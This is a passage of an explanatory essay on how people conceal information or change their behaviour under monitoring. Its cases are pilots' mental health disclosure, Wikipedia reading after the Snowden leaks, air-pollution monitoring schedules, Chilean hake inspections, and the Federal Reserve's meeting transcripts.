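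The pilots with symptoms were the least willing to report them. Among pilots who answered the question, 68% of those whose anxiety scores indicated a disorder did not want to tell the examiner, compared with 27% of those without anxiety symptoms. An examiner who relied on pilots to report their symptoms would miss far more of the anxious ones than the overall figure suggests. Fear of losing a certificate could itself make a pilot anxious, so it is unclear from these figures whether the anxiety or the reluctance came first. In the past year, 114 of the pilots had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist, but only 21 had seen an aviation or occupational doctor about a psychological problem.

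The French survey measured what pilots are willing to disclose, not what they had hidden. Percheron and colleagues did not compare the answers with examiners' files, and the pilots who chose to respond may have been unusually troubled or unusually annoyed with the rules. A US survey of 3,765 civilian pilots, cited by Minoretti (2025) in *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, comes closer to measuring behavior. Because they feared losing their certificates, 26.8% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire, and 56.1% had avoided health care. Minoretti also cites a Canadian survey of 1,405 pilots, in which 46% had avoided or delayed care for a symptom. Avoiding care seems to be more common than misleading the examiner, and more dangerous, because a pilot who misleads the examiner may still be getting treatment from someone else.

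For *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues* (2024), Cross, Wallace and colleagues interviewed 21 pilots from five large US airlines. All of them believed that reporting any mental health issue could threaten their license, whatever the regulator or the company told them. Most were glad that their airlines offered support, but 17 would not use it. One advised colleagues to "become John Doe, pay out of pocket, get it fixed, and move on." Another had not reported seeing a professional about his divorce. A third said an examiner had looked at his application and suggested that he check an answer before the exam continued. Similarly, some psychiatrists tell patients not to reveal anything they would have to report. The interviews are weak evidence of how common such conduct is, since the pilots were volunteers from online forums. But they explain why a pilot might hide a problem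 that would not have ended his career.

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* that, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about 0.1% of applicants who disclose a health issue are ultimately denied a certificate. But an expert panel convened by the FAA found that about 20% of pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health issue are initially disqualified, according to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026). Getting approval to fly while taking an antidepressant can take more than a year. The two percentages cover different groups, since the first includes all health issues, but together they suggest that pilots mainly risk a long and expensive suspension, which a pilot with a mortgage may fear almost as much as a permanent ban.

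### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Regulators could try to make pilots more candid by reducing the consequences of disclosure. According to AOPA's *FAA updates mental health certification guidance*, the FAA had already let examiners certify some pilots with past anxiety or depression without sending the case to the agency, if the pilots had taken no medication for two years. On July 29, 2026, it also made renewals easier for pilots with current conditions. Under the FAA's *AASI for Anxiety, Depression, and Related Conditions PATH* (2026), an FAA physician still makes the first decision, but the pilot's own examiner can then renew the certificate. The FAA also stopped requiring a report from the airline's chief pilot for most applications involving antidepressants, so fewer applicants have to involve a manager.

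These changes mostly help pilots who have already disclosed a condition. A pilot who has told nobody about his depression must still disclose it and wait for the FAA. Even a pilot on the new path has a reason to hide a relapse, because new psychiatric symptoms require the examiner to send the case back to the agency. The agency has added advice on counseling to its guide for examiners, but AVweb's *FAA Adds Mental Health Counseling Guidance To AME Guide* notes that the certification rules appear unchanged.

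Congress may go further. In September 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical regulations and authorize up to $15 million a year to train more examiners and reduce the backlog of cases. The House passed its own version a year earlier but must act again before the bill can become law (Ryan, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, 2026). In October, FAA officials outlined plans to shorten reviews and simplify the requirements for certain conditions (Ryan, *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*, 2026).

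The European Union acted earlier, after the Germanwings crash, by requiring airlines to give all pilots access to support programs and to arrange a psychological assessment before hiring them, according to AVweb's *EASA Expands Mental-Health Rules For Pilots*. In its *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-105 (A)* (2025), EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has since proposed merging the medical rules for aircrew with those for air traffic controllers, but the proposal is not yet law.

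There is no clear evidence so far that any of these reforms has led pilots to disclose more. The American changes of 2026 are too recent to judge. European support programs are older, and Minoretti considers programs in which trained pilots counsel their colleagues among the most promising measures. But a pilot who confides in a colleague has not necessarily told an examiner, and several of the pilots Cross and colleagues interviewed distrusted such programs.

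The strongest argument for reform is that 54.0% of the French pilots said they would report symptoms if their careers were protected, but the question was hypothetical and assumed a guarantee they could trust. The American pilots did not believe the assurances they already had, and in Iraq, named respondents who were promised confidentiality may still have been less open about PTSD than anonymous ones. A change in the rules might therefore achieve little until pilots see colleagues disclose a condition and keep flying.

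To find out whether a reform works, regulators would need to compare examiners' records with anonymous surveys, both before and after it. Suppose that before the reform, examiners record depression in 1% of pilots and an anonymous survey finds it in 4%, so examiners are recording a quarter of the cases. If the figures after the reform are 2% and 4%, examiners are recording half of the cases. If they are 2% and 8%, examiners are recording twice as many cases as before, but still only a quarter of the total.

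## Wikipedia reading after the 2013 surveillance revelations

Unlike soldiers and pilots who leave symptoms off a form, most people who look up car bombs in an encyclopedia have nothing to hide, but they may still stop if they think a government is watching.

On June 6, 2013, the Guardian and the Washington Post reported on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts electronic communications for the US government. The first stories revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Verizon customers, and that a program called PRISM drew data from large internet companies. Later stories covered emails, online chats and browsing histories. The surveillance had begun before the public learned of it from these stories. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) cites a 2014 survey in which 87% of US adults had heard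 at least a little about the surveillance.

### Giving up lawful reading

In the classic account of chilling effects, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people give up lawful activities because they fear prosecution and cannot be sure that the legal system will recognize their innocence. Daniel Solove later extended the theory to surveillance, arguing that readers who don't expect prosecution may still avoid a topic because officials might label them deviant or their records might leak. US courts have been skeptical. In February 2013, four months before the disclosures, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because it considered the plaintiffs' fears too speculative.

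A chilling effect mainly hurts the people being watched, unlike concealment, which hurts whoever is watching. If nervous readers avoid articles about terrorism, the NSA may lose nothing of value, but the public knows less about a subject that affects how it votes.

Wikipedia's page counts are a good place to look for such a loss, because readers who fear the NSA have no reason to react to Wikipedia's counter. A reader who hides his identity with Tor, a browser designed for anonymity, still adds to the count. The count falls if he stops reading about the subject or reads about it on another site instead. Switching sites would be avoidance, as when Maryland's patients stayed away from the clinic. Penney acknowledges that his data cannot distinguish readers who stopped from those who switched.

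### 48 articles over 32 months

Penney needed articles that people might hesitate to open. He found 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on the US Department of Homeland Security's public list of terms it looks for on social media. They ranged from "dirty bomb" and "Taliban" to "Nigeria" and "recruitment". He did not assume that readers knew of the list. He checked whether the topics seemed sensitive by asking 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.62, below the midpoint of 3, with improvised explosive devices at 3.46 and Nigeria at 2.07. Most of the topics seem to have worried people only mildly.

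He then added up the articles' views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total. His main method was an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

monthly views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since the event

Here "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, *a* is the starting level, and *b* is the monthly growth before the disclosures. The change in level, *c*, is the sudden step from the first line to the second, and the change in trend, *d*, is the difference between their slopes. A drop in level without a change in trend would mean that readership fell once and then grew or shrank at its old pace.

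The article on Hamas distorted the results. It drew 928,533 and 1,220,490 views during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, compared with an average of 71,912 in the other months, so Penney ran the analysis both with and without it. Without it, views of the other 47 articles were growing by 41,421 a month until the disclosures, when they immediately dropped by 693,617 and then shrank by 26,092 a month. With the Hamas article included, the immediate drop was larger, but views then grew slightly, and the change in trend was not statistically significant. Leaving the article out is reasonable, because a war in Gaza has little to do with fear of the NSA, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving it out.

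| Comparison | Monthly views before | Fall | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average month before and after, all 48 articles | 2,775,709 | 526,614 | 19% |
| Immediate drop, all 48 articles | 2,960,778 | 995,085 | 34% |
| Immediate drop, 47 articles without Hamas | 2,893,553 | 693,617 | 24% |
| Immediate drop, 30 of the more sensitive articles | 854,755 | 225,867 | 26% |

These different comparisons explain why press accounts disagreed. The 20% that Common Dreams (2016) reported is the fall in average monthly views, which Penney puts at 19.5%, although his totals work out at 19.0%. The "nearly 30 percent" in *Chilling Effects* (2016), an announcement from Citizen Lab, the Toronto research group where Penney was a fellow, seems to refer to the immediate drop, though it lies between his two estimates. The immediate drop is larger than the fall in the average because readership had been growing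 and so fell from a high point. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that monthly views had risen from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the disclosures.

### The rest of Wikipedia

Views of the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% in June 2013, so part of the drop in views of the 47 terrorism-related articles reflected a site-wide decline. Penney estimates that surveillance could account for about 10 percentage points of the articles' drop.

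He also examined articles that should not have made readers nervous. Views of 34 articles about infrastructure, such as "bridge" and "port authority", dropped by only 2%. Neither this group nor a group of 26 of Wikipedia's most popular articles showed a statistically significant change.

Articles about domestic security, such as those on US government agencies, are harder to interpret. After Penney removed two with unusual spikes, views of the remaining 23 fell by about 19%, close to the 26% drop for the more sensitive terrorism articles. He calls the 19% drop statistically insignificant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.01, which researchers would normally call significant. When he corrected for the similarity between neighboring months, the drop shrank to 7% for the security articles but stayed at 25% for the terrorism articles. The correction therefore widens the gap between the two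 groups from about 7 points to 18. It is a standard correction, but an estimate that changes this much is imprecise.

### Boston, summer and mobile phones

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015, and Penney later gave evidence on its behalf. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), the government's statistician argued that the decline had begun too early for Snowden to have caused it. Total views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Of the 48 articles, 18 had their best month between January and April 2013, three times as many as expected if peaks fell at random, and only two peaked in May. Penney's model could not detect an earlier turning point because he had set the break in the trend at June. When Salzberg moved the break to May, the model showed a reversal there as well.

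In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that readership could drop in June without having peaked in May. He compared versions of the model with a break in March, April, May or June, and June fitted best in 46 of 48 tests. This is a good answer to the criticism that any month would fit equally well. But the tests used overlapping data, so they amount to far fewer than 48 independent confirmations, and they cannot show why readership changed in June.

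Penney also pointed out that views of the most sensitive articles, including those on car bombs and improvised explosive devices, dropped in June. But people are likely to look up these articles after an attack, so fading interest in the Boston bombing could produce a similar drop. The article on ammonium nitrate drew 138,363 views in April 2013, compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May. A fertilizer plant that stored the chemical exploded in West, Texas, two days after the Boston bombing, and that explosion may explain the spike better than the bombing does. When Penney replaced the April figure with the average of the neighboring months, the drop in June remained.

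Salzberg complained that the model ignored the seasons as well as the news. Penney saw no reason for people to read less about terrorism in summer, but the same articles had also lost readers in the summer of 2012, perhaps because many students were on vacation. A press article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) raises another possibility, that the scandal distracted people from terrorism without frightening them.

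Salzberg showed that readership of the comparison articles and the terrorism articles followed different trends before June 2013. Views of the terrorism articles were growing, while views of the infrastructure articles were falling and views of the security articles had no clear trend. The comparison therefore rules out fewer of these explanations than it would if the trends had matched.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, the Signpost, praised Penney's careful methods but noted that he had counted only desktop views. Readers were gradually moving to mobile phones, which could explain part of the slow decline after June 2013 but hardly a sudden drop. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole did include phone views, so their continued growth does not rule out this explanation.

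Phone views also make it hard to tell how long the drop lasted. Salzberg added data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found many months in which the articles averaged 60,000 to 70,000 views each, about as many as in the best months before the disclosures. Penney replied that the newer data included views from phones, which could exceed 100,000 a month for a single article. Penney's own data end in August 2014, so neither man's figures can show whether readers stayed away after that.

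In his *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), Salzberg repeated that even if there was a chilling effect, it could not be traced to Upstream, the NSA program Wikimedia was challenging. This mattered for the lawsuit but matters less for whether news of surveillance deters readers. The court eventually dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets, according to Midpage's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*.

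Penney's study makes some chilling effect likely. The immediate drop is much better supported than the lasting decline, and an estimate of about 10 percentage points is easier to defend than the 20% or 30% reported in the press. Even that estimate depends on the assumption that news events and the seasons affected the terrorism articles no more than the rest of Wikipedia.

### Searches, surveys and an experiment

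Penney modeled his study on *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, in which Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after June 2013. They found that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%. Penney (2018) notes in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that the version published in 2017 put the drop at 4%. Their data were limited because Google provided only relative figures, scaled from 0 to 100, and the series ended in December 2013. Some people may also have switched to another search engine. But Wikipedia reading fell too, and the drop in searches supports the view that the effect was real but modest.

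It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor from May 2013 to January 2014. He found that people began protecting their privacy more after the disclosures but soon went back to their old habits. Using privacy tools is different from reading about terrorism, so his result does not contradict Penney's, but it is a reason to doubt that most people stayed frightened for long.

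Surveys suggest larger effects. Penney's declaration summarizes several of them:

- In a Pew survey from the winter of 2014–15, 34% of Americans who knew about the surveillance had taken at least one step to hide information from the government.
- Of 520 American writers surveyed by the writers' organization PEN in October 2013, 16% had avoided searches or websites on controversial or suspicious topics.
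- In Penney's own survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, published in 2017, 78% said that awareness of government surveillance would make them more careful about what they searched for.

The writers may have been unusually worried, and Penney's respondents were predicting their own behavior. Many studies have found that people express more concern about privacy than they show in practice. But page counts cannot detect readers who take precautions and keep reading, so surveys may capture responses that Wikipedia's data miss.

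An experiment can avoid the problems with Boston, the seasons and phones. Elizabeth Stoycheff showed participants terms of agreement reminding them that the government could intercept their online activities. According to Penney's summary, the reminder made people less willing to express political views, especially if they thought their views were unpopular. This is better evidence that surveillance can cause self-censorship, but it concerns speaking rather than reading, and people may react more strongly to a fresh reminder than to news they read months ago. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert also ran an experiment and found little sign of a chilling effect, but their participants risked public embarrassment rather than government surveillance, and had partly chosen that risk.

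### What the NSA lost

Falling page views provide almost no evidence about the people the NSA was looking for. The 48 articles got about 2.5 million views a month. If 1,000 people planning attacks had each opened ten of them every month, they would have accounted for 0.4% of the views. All of them could have moved to other sites without any visible effect on Penney's graphs. They could also have kept reading the articles while innocent readers left, in which case the NSA would have had slightly fewer false leads.

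Evidence about militants has to come from other sources, and it is disputed. In November 2013, Iain Lobban, the head of Britain's electronic intelligence agency GCHQ, told a parliamentary committee that his agency had seen its targets discuss the disclosures almost daily. He said some terrorist groups were discussing how to avoid communication methods they now considered vulnerable. GCHQ was well placed to notice this, but it also had an interest in emphasizing the leak's damage, and Lobban did not give enough detail in public for outsiders to check his claims.

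Recorded Future, a company that analyzes online threats, offered public evidence in *How Al-Qaeda Uses Encryption Post-Snowden* (2014). Al-Qaeda's supporters had used an encryption program called Mujahideen Secrets since 2007. Three organizations, including the Islamic State, released new encryption tools within three to five months of the first disclosures. Recorded Future concluded that the pace of innovation had increased.

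Flashpoint, another company that tracks militants online, disagreed in *Measuring the Impact of the Snowden Leaks on the Use of Encryption by Online Jihadists* (2014). It found that the underlying encryption methods had hardly changed, and that the new tools mainly extended them to phones and instant messages. Militants had also long assumed that intelligence agencies were watching them. Osama bin Laden, for example, had relied on couriers for years to avoid phones and the internet.

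The timing of the new tools is suggestive, but three releases are too few to establish a trend, and the developers might have extended encryption to phones anyway. Both companies also relied on what militants released or discussed in public. Such material can show which tools existed, but not how many people used them or whether the NSA could still read their messages.

Militants could also become harder for the NSA to monitor without changing their behavior. In April 2016, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said the disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. A militant who had never heard of Snowden and kept using the same messaging app would have become harder to monitor once the app's maker started encrypting everyone's messages.

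## Air pollution and fish sales under inspection schedules

After June 2013, Wikipedia's readers knew that the NSA was monitoring the internet, but not when or whom. Some regulators, by contrast, publish their inspection dates in advance. People who know the dates can behave well on those days only, so an inspector's records may be accurate but misleading about the rest of the year.

### Cleaner air one day in six

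The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, dust and exhaust, in each county's air. State and local agencies measure it. Most of their monitors draw air through a filter, which a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to analyze. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled every day and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day. The EPA therefore let many sites sample one day in six, and at the end of each year it posted the next year's sampling dates on its website.

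*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) investigated whether the air was dirtier on the other five days, when the monitors were off. A NASA satellite passes over the US every morning at about 10:30 and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block over each square of land ten kilometers across. Local officials had no reason to react to the satellite, so it could serve as a second measure.

Zou used satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle did not differ significantly from one another. Weekends cannot explain the pattern, because monitored days fall on every day of the week equally often.

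Several checks suggest that the calendar caused the gap. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the one-in-six calendar but measured pollutants that have no legal limit. Zou also followed 490 places where a one-in-six site closed. The gap there was about 2.1% while the sites were running and disappeared after they closed.

After monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days when they would have sampled and hardly changed on the others. It seems that polluters had been cutting emissions on the one day in six that was monitored, without emitting more on the other five to compensate. The monitoring did deter pollution, but only on that day, which the EPA treated as typical of the other five.

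A gap of 1.6% could determine whether a county met the annual pollution limit. If particles at ground level varied as much as the satellite's measure, which covers the whole column of air, the monitors would have understated average pollution by about 1.3%. A county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms per cubic meter would then have recorded 14.9, which was within the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time.

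The gap exceeded 7% after a month in which the county's pollution had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when recent air had been clean. Counties with the largest gaps tended to have dirtier air and a history of violations, and clustered in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. Many had a large wood products industry. Wood plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can probably move production by a day more easily than a coal power station that runs around the clock.

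### Who coordinated the cuts

A single factory gains little from cleaner air on a monitored day, because the EPA judges the county as a whole. Factories also don't usually see last month's readings, which seem to have determined when the cuts happened. Local governments have the readings and a motive, because if a county violates the limit, its factories face stricter and more expensive rules, and the EPA can eventually block highway funding.

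Zou found one kind of coordination in public records. When local agencies expect bad air, they can declare an "Action Day" and ask residents to drive less and save energy. An earlier study found that these warnings reduced traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3% to 3.5%. In records from 346 areas, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a day when the monitors ran. Agencies that cared only about health would have no reason to prefer those days.

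Zou estimates that the calendar influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, far too few to explain the whole gap. He could not observe whether officials also asked factories to cut production. The argument that local governments coordinated the cuts is therefore based mainly on their motive and the timing of the cuts.

More frequent sampling seems to help. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a significant gap at the sites far from any daily monitor. Random dates would be harder to arrange, because technicians need to know when to change the filters, and they work for the same state and local governments that may be coordinating the cuts.

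### Monitors that stopped before bad air

When a monitor runs every day, polluters have no unmonitored days to exploit, but the monitor's operator can still switch it off. In September 2013, two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge closed for five days, causing huge traffic jams. The closure, which the press called "Bridgegate", turned out to be political revenge. A particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from September 6 to 18, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed a malfunction. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, so an operator who wanted to hide the fumes would have had to know about the closure in advance.

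Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a pattern in missing pollution readings over many years. Under EPA rules, a monitor can typically miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and the agency leaves the missing days out of its calculations. An operator who skips the dirtiest days therefore lowers the recorded average. The state agencies that run the monitors often forecast air quality too, so they know which days to skip.

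The three economists used public pollution alerts to identify when the agencies expected high pollution. If monitors failed only by accident, they should fail no more often around an alert than at other times. The Jersey City monitor normally produced readings on 88% of scheduled days. Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, this share was ten percentage points lower during the week of the alert and about 28 points lower on the day itself. To see whether chance could explain the drop, Mu and her colleagues moved the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these shuffles produced a weekly difference at least as large as the real one.

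They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, and 11.7% of them, or about 159, had a pattern that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Chance alone should produce about 68 such monitors, so some of the 159 are almost certainly false positives, and the test alone cannot identify which ones.

Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the suspicious monitors. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 monitors were suspicious, compared with about four expected by chance. Chicago and Philadelphia also had many monitors, but very few were suspicious. Within the same state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county was violating a federal limit, where officials had the most to gain from missing data.

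When Mu and colleagues showed EPA officials the results, the officials offered a more innocent explanation, that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a coming pollution episode. The economists replied that such maintenance would make the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to measure. The gaps in monitoring are a good reason to distrust the data, but they do not prove that anyone meant to hide pollution.

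The economists estimated particle levels on the missing days from nearby monitors and from a model that uses satellite data. At the suspicious monitors, the missing days included more very polluted days than the recorded ones did, and 23% of the missing days would have exceeded the annual limit value of 15. At the other monitors, missing and recorded days looked similar. If the shutdowns were deliberate, they hid the pollution without reducing it. The EPA could remove the incentive to switch off monitors on bad days by filling the gaps with such estimates.

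### When to announce where the police will be

Lazear (2006) argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* that whether inspection dates should be secret depends on how much monitoring there is and how much people gain by breaking the rule. Secrecy seems like a remedy if people would follow the rule only on published dates.

Suppose drivers value speeding at 50 per mile, the fine is 300, and the police can patrol 10 of the road's 100 miles. If they keep the location secret, a driver who speeds on any given mile has a one-in-ten chance of a fine, so the expected fine is 30. That is less than 50, so everyone speeds everywhere. If the police announce which 10 miles they will patrol, a driver who speeds there is certain to be fined 300, so everyone speeds only on the other 90 miles.

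Now suppose the police can patrol 20 miles. If they keep the locations secret, the expected fine rises to 60 per mile, which is more than speeding is worth, so nobody speeds. Announcing the locations would remove most of this deterrence, because drivers would know which 80 miles they could speed on without being fined.

| Miles patrolled | Expected fine per mile if secret | Miles without speeding if secret | Miles without speeding if announced |
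|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 100 | 20 |

Secrecy works better once the police patrol more than a sixth of the road, since a sixth of 300 is 50. Below that point, secret patrols are spread too thin to deter anyone, and the police do better to concentrate patrols where drivers can see them.

Lazear was mainly interested in school tests. Students who find learning hard may give up on a test that could cover anything, just as drivers ignore a small chance of a fine. For these students, he recommended announcing exactly what the test requires, even though they will then study little else.

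The example assumes that drivers know how many miles the police patrol, care only about the average penalty, and all value speeding equally. The last assumption produces the jump from 0 to 100 miles. If half the drivers valued speeding at only 20, secretly patrolling 10 miles would stop that half from speeding on the whole road. This would prevent much more speeding than announcing which 10 miles are patrolled, which would stop everybody on those miles only.

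Lazear also compares only how many people obey, but regulators often want an accurate record as well. A secret schedule can provide one even when it deters nobody. If the EPA could keep its sampling dates secret, local governments might decide that clean air every day was too expensive and stop making the cuts they now make on sampling days. The air would be slightly dirtier on one day in six, but the readings would represent the whole year.

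The example's most important assumption is that offenders cannot hide from an inspector who is present. Announcing a patrol protects those 10 miles only because a driver who speeds there is always fined. If drivers had a device that evaded the radar nine times out of ten, the expected fine on a patrolled mile would drop from 300 to 30, and they would speed in front of the police. Hiding would weaken secret patrols too, but an announcement would also let drivers know where they need to switch the device on.

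### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

Fish sellers in Chile had such a way to hide. The government bans catching or selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Chileans on low and middle incomes eat more hake than any other fish, and they get most of it from outdoor markets. The sellers move between neighborhoods in groups called circuits, and usually set up in the same place on the same two days each week.

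Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran an experiment with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. They randomly chose 83 of 106 circuits for inspections. Anyone caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. In 39 circuits, inspectors came on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine. In the other 44, they came on random days but made the same number of visits per week. The researchers also varied this number across circuits, giving some one visit a week and others two.

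Inspectors' records could not show how well this worked, so the researchers sent undercover shoppers. Most were women between 40 and 50, like typical customers, and they did not know which markets had been chosen for inspections. They asked for hake even if they couldn't see any, as regular customers did, so the sellers had little reason to suspect them.

The share of stalls that openly displayed fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more in circuits with inspections alone than in untreated ones. For hake in any form, including fish hidden at the back or sold as frozen, the difference was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports a reduction of more than 60% in visible hake. That figure covers only what an inspector could see from the front of the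 stall, so it overstates the benefit to the hake population.

The schedule made a large difference. The table gives the effects on hake in any form, compared with untreated circuits, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's estimates of the cost of saving one fish:

| Policy | Change in stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6.0 | $13.11 |
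| Unpredictable inspections | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| Two inspections a week | −7.0 | $17.79 |
| One inspection a week | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign for consumers | −13.1 | $4.98 |

Predictable inspections may well have had no effect. Unpredictable ones worked better, and if the two were equally effective, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time (p = 0.036). Unpredictable inspections also cost less per fish saved, even though the fisheries service had to keep inspectors on call.

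J-PAL's summary also describes less frequent inspections as more effective. That claim is much less certain, because the difference between one and two visits a week could well be due to chance (p = 0.28).

### How the sellers adapted

Some sellers put their hake in a cooler behind their price board. Others laid it on ice and told inspectors that it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors fined sellers for it much less often. Many sellers admitted to the undercover shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

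These tricks spread during September. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, so an inspector who recognized only fresh hake on open display would have missed most of them. In untreated markets more than ten kilometers from any inspected circuit, the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake after the inspections began.

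Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the spread with a model in which each inspection teaches a seller two things: how likely another visit is, and what inspectors overlook. If she hides her hake, she can expect to earn:

profit = *v* − fine × *p* × (1 − *g*) − *c*

Here *v* is what she earns from selling hake, *p* is the chance of an inspection, *g* is the chance that hiding works, and *c* is what hiding costs her in effort and lost customers. Suppose she earns $20 a day from hake. At first she expects an inspection on one day in 20 and knows no good way to hide the fish. Her expected fine is $10 a day, so she sells openly. After several visits, she expects an inspection on one day in five. Her expected fine from selling openly is now $40, more than she earns. But if she has also learned that a hidden cooler works 70% of the time, using it cuts her expected fine to $12. If hiding costs her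 $5, she makes $3 a day on average, so she keeps selling.

In this model, frequent inspections can backfire in the short run because sellers learn the loopholes sooner. The data fit this loosely, since sellers who got more visits were selling more hake by the end of the month than those who got fewer. But in the model's simulations, the advantage of rarer visits lasts only until everybody knows the loopholes. After that, more inspections deter more sales. The experiment lasted one month, so it could not test this.

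Sellers also avoided inspections by moving their sales. The same seller was more likely to offer hake, and less likely to hide it, at markets and on weekdays where she had not met an inspector. She was more likely to close her stall altogether where inspectors did come. This helps explain why predictable visits achieved so little, and it resembles the way Lazear's drivers speed on the miles without police. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within a circuit, partly for convenience.

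The undercover shoppers found much that inspectors missed, but probably not everything. A nervous seller could have sold from the cooler only to customers she knew. If sellers in inspected circuits were more nervous than sellers elsewhere, inspections reduced sales by less than the shoppers' figures suggest.

### Telling customers about the ban

The experiment also tested a way to reduce sales without catching anyone. In randomly chosen neighborhoods, the fisheries service mailed letters, handed out flyers and put up posters asking people to respect the hake ban. Where it ran this campaign without inspections, the share of stalls selling any hake fell by 13.1 percentage points more than in untreated circuits, though the difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Adding inspections to the campaign had no clear further benefit.

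The shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in the circuits that had only the campaign. Sellers can hide hake from inspectors in a cooler behind the counter, but that doesn't help them if customers no longer want it. Customers at these markets also reported buying hake less than half as often as those in untreated circuits, although some may have been embarrassed to admit a purchase after reading the flyers.

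In 2016, the Chilean government expanded the information campaign and ran similar ones for three other species. Unpredictable inspections had cost slightly less per fish saved than the campaign, but the government expected sellers to keep finding new ways around them.

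## The US Federal Reserve's committee after its transcripts became public

In 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned that the public would one day read what they said in meetings. This gave them a reason to hide disagreements with their chairman, much as Chilean fish sellers could hide hake in a cooler. They could keep quiet, or raise the disagreement in his office before the meeting started.

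The FOMC sets US monetary policy, mainly by choosing a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. It normally meets eight times a year. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks, only five of whom vote at a time. Under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006, each meeting included two main discussions. In the first, members took turns describing the economy, largely from prepared remarks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Then they voted, usually for his proposal.

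### Transcripts in a locked drawer

Until 1976, the committee produced a detailed narrative of each meeting and released it after five years. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history published by the Kansas City reserve bank, recounts that a law student sued for faster access and the chairman, Arthur Burns, persuaded the committee to stop writing the narratives. Staff still taped the meetings and typed up the tapes to help them prepare short minutes. Burns told them to keep the typescripts in case the committee had to produce the narratives after all. The staff reused the tapes, but the typescripts piled up in four locked file drawers near the chairman's office. A senior official later sought permission to destroy them, but nobody would give it because President Nixon's tapes had made destroying government recordings a sensitive matter.

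Most committee members believed that the staff erased the tapes of their meetings and kept no transcript. In October 1993, Henry Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who wanted the Fed to release videotapes of its meetings within months, called the members to testify about their records. Greenspan said on a conference call on October 15 that the transcripts existed, and he told Congress four days later. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended this policy to future meetings. According to Todd, five years was the longest delay that Greenspan and others thought the Justice Department would defend.

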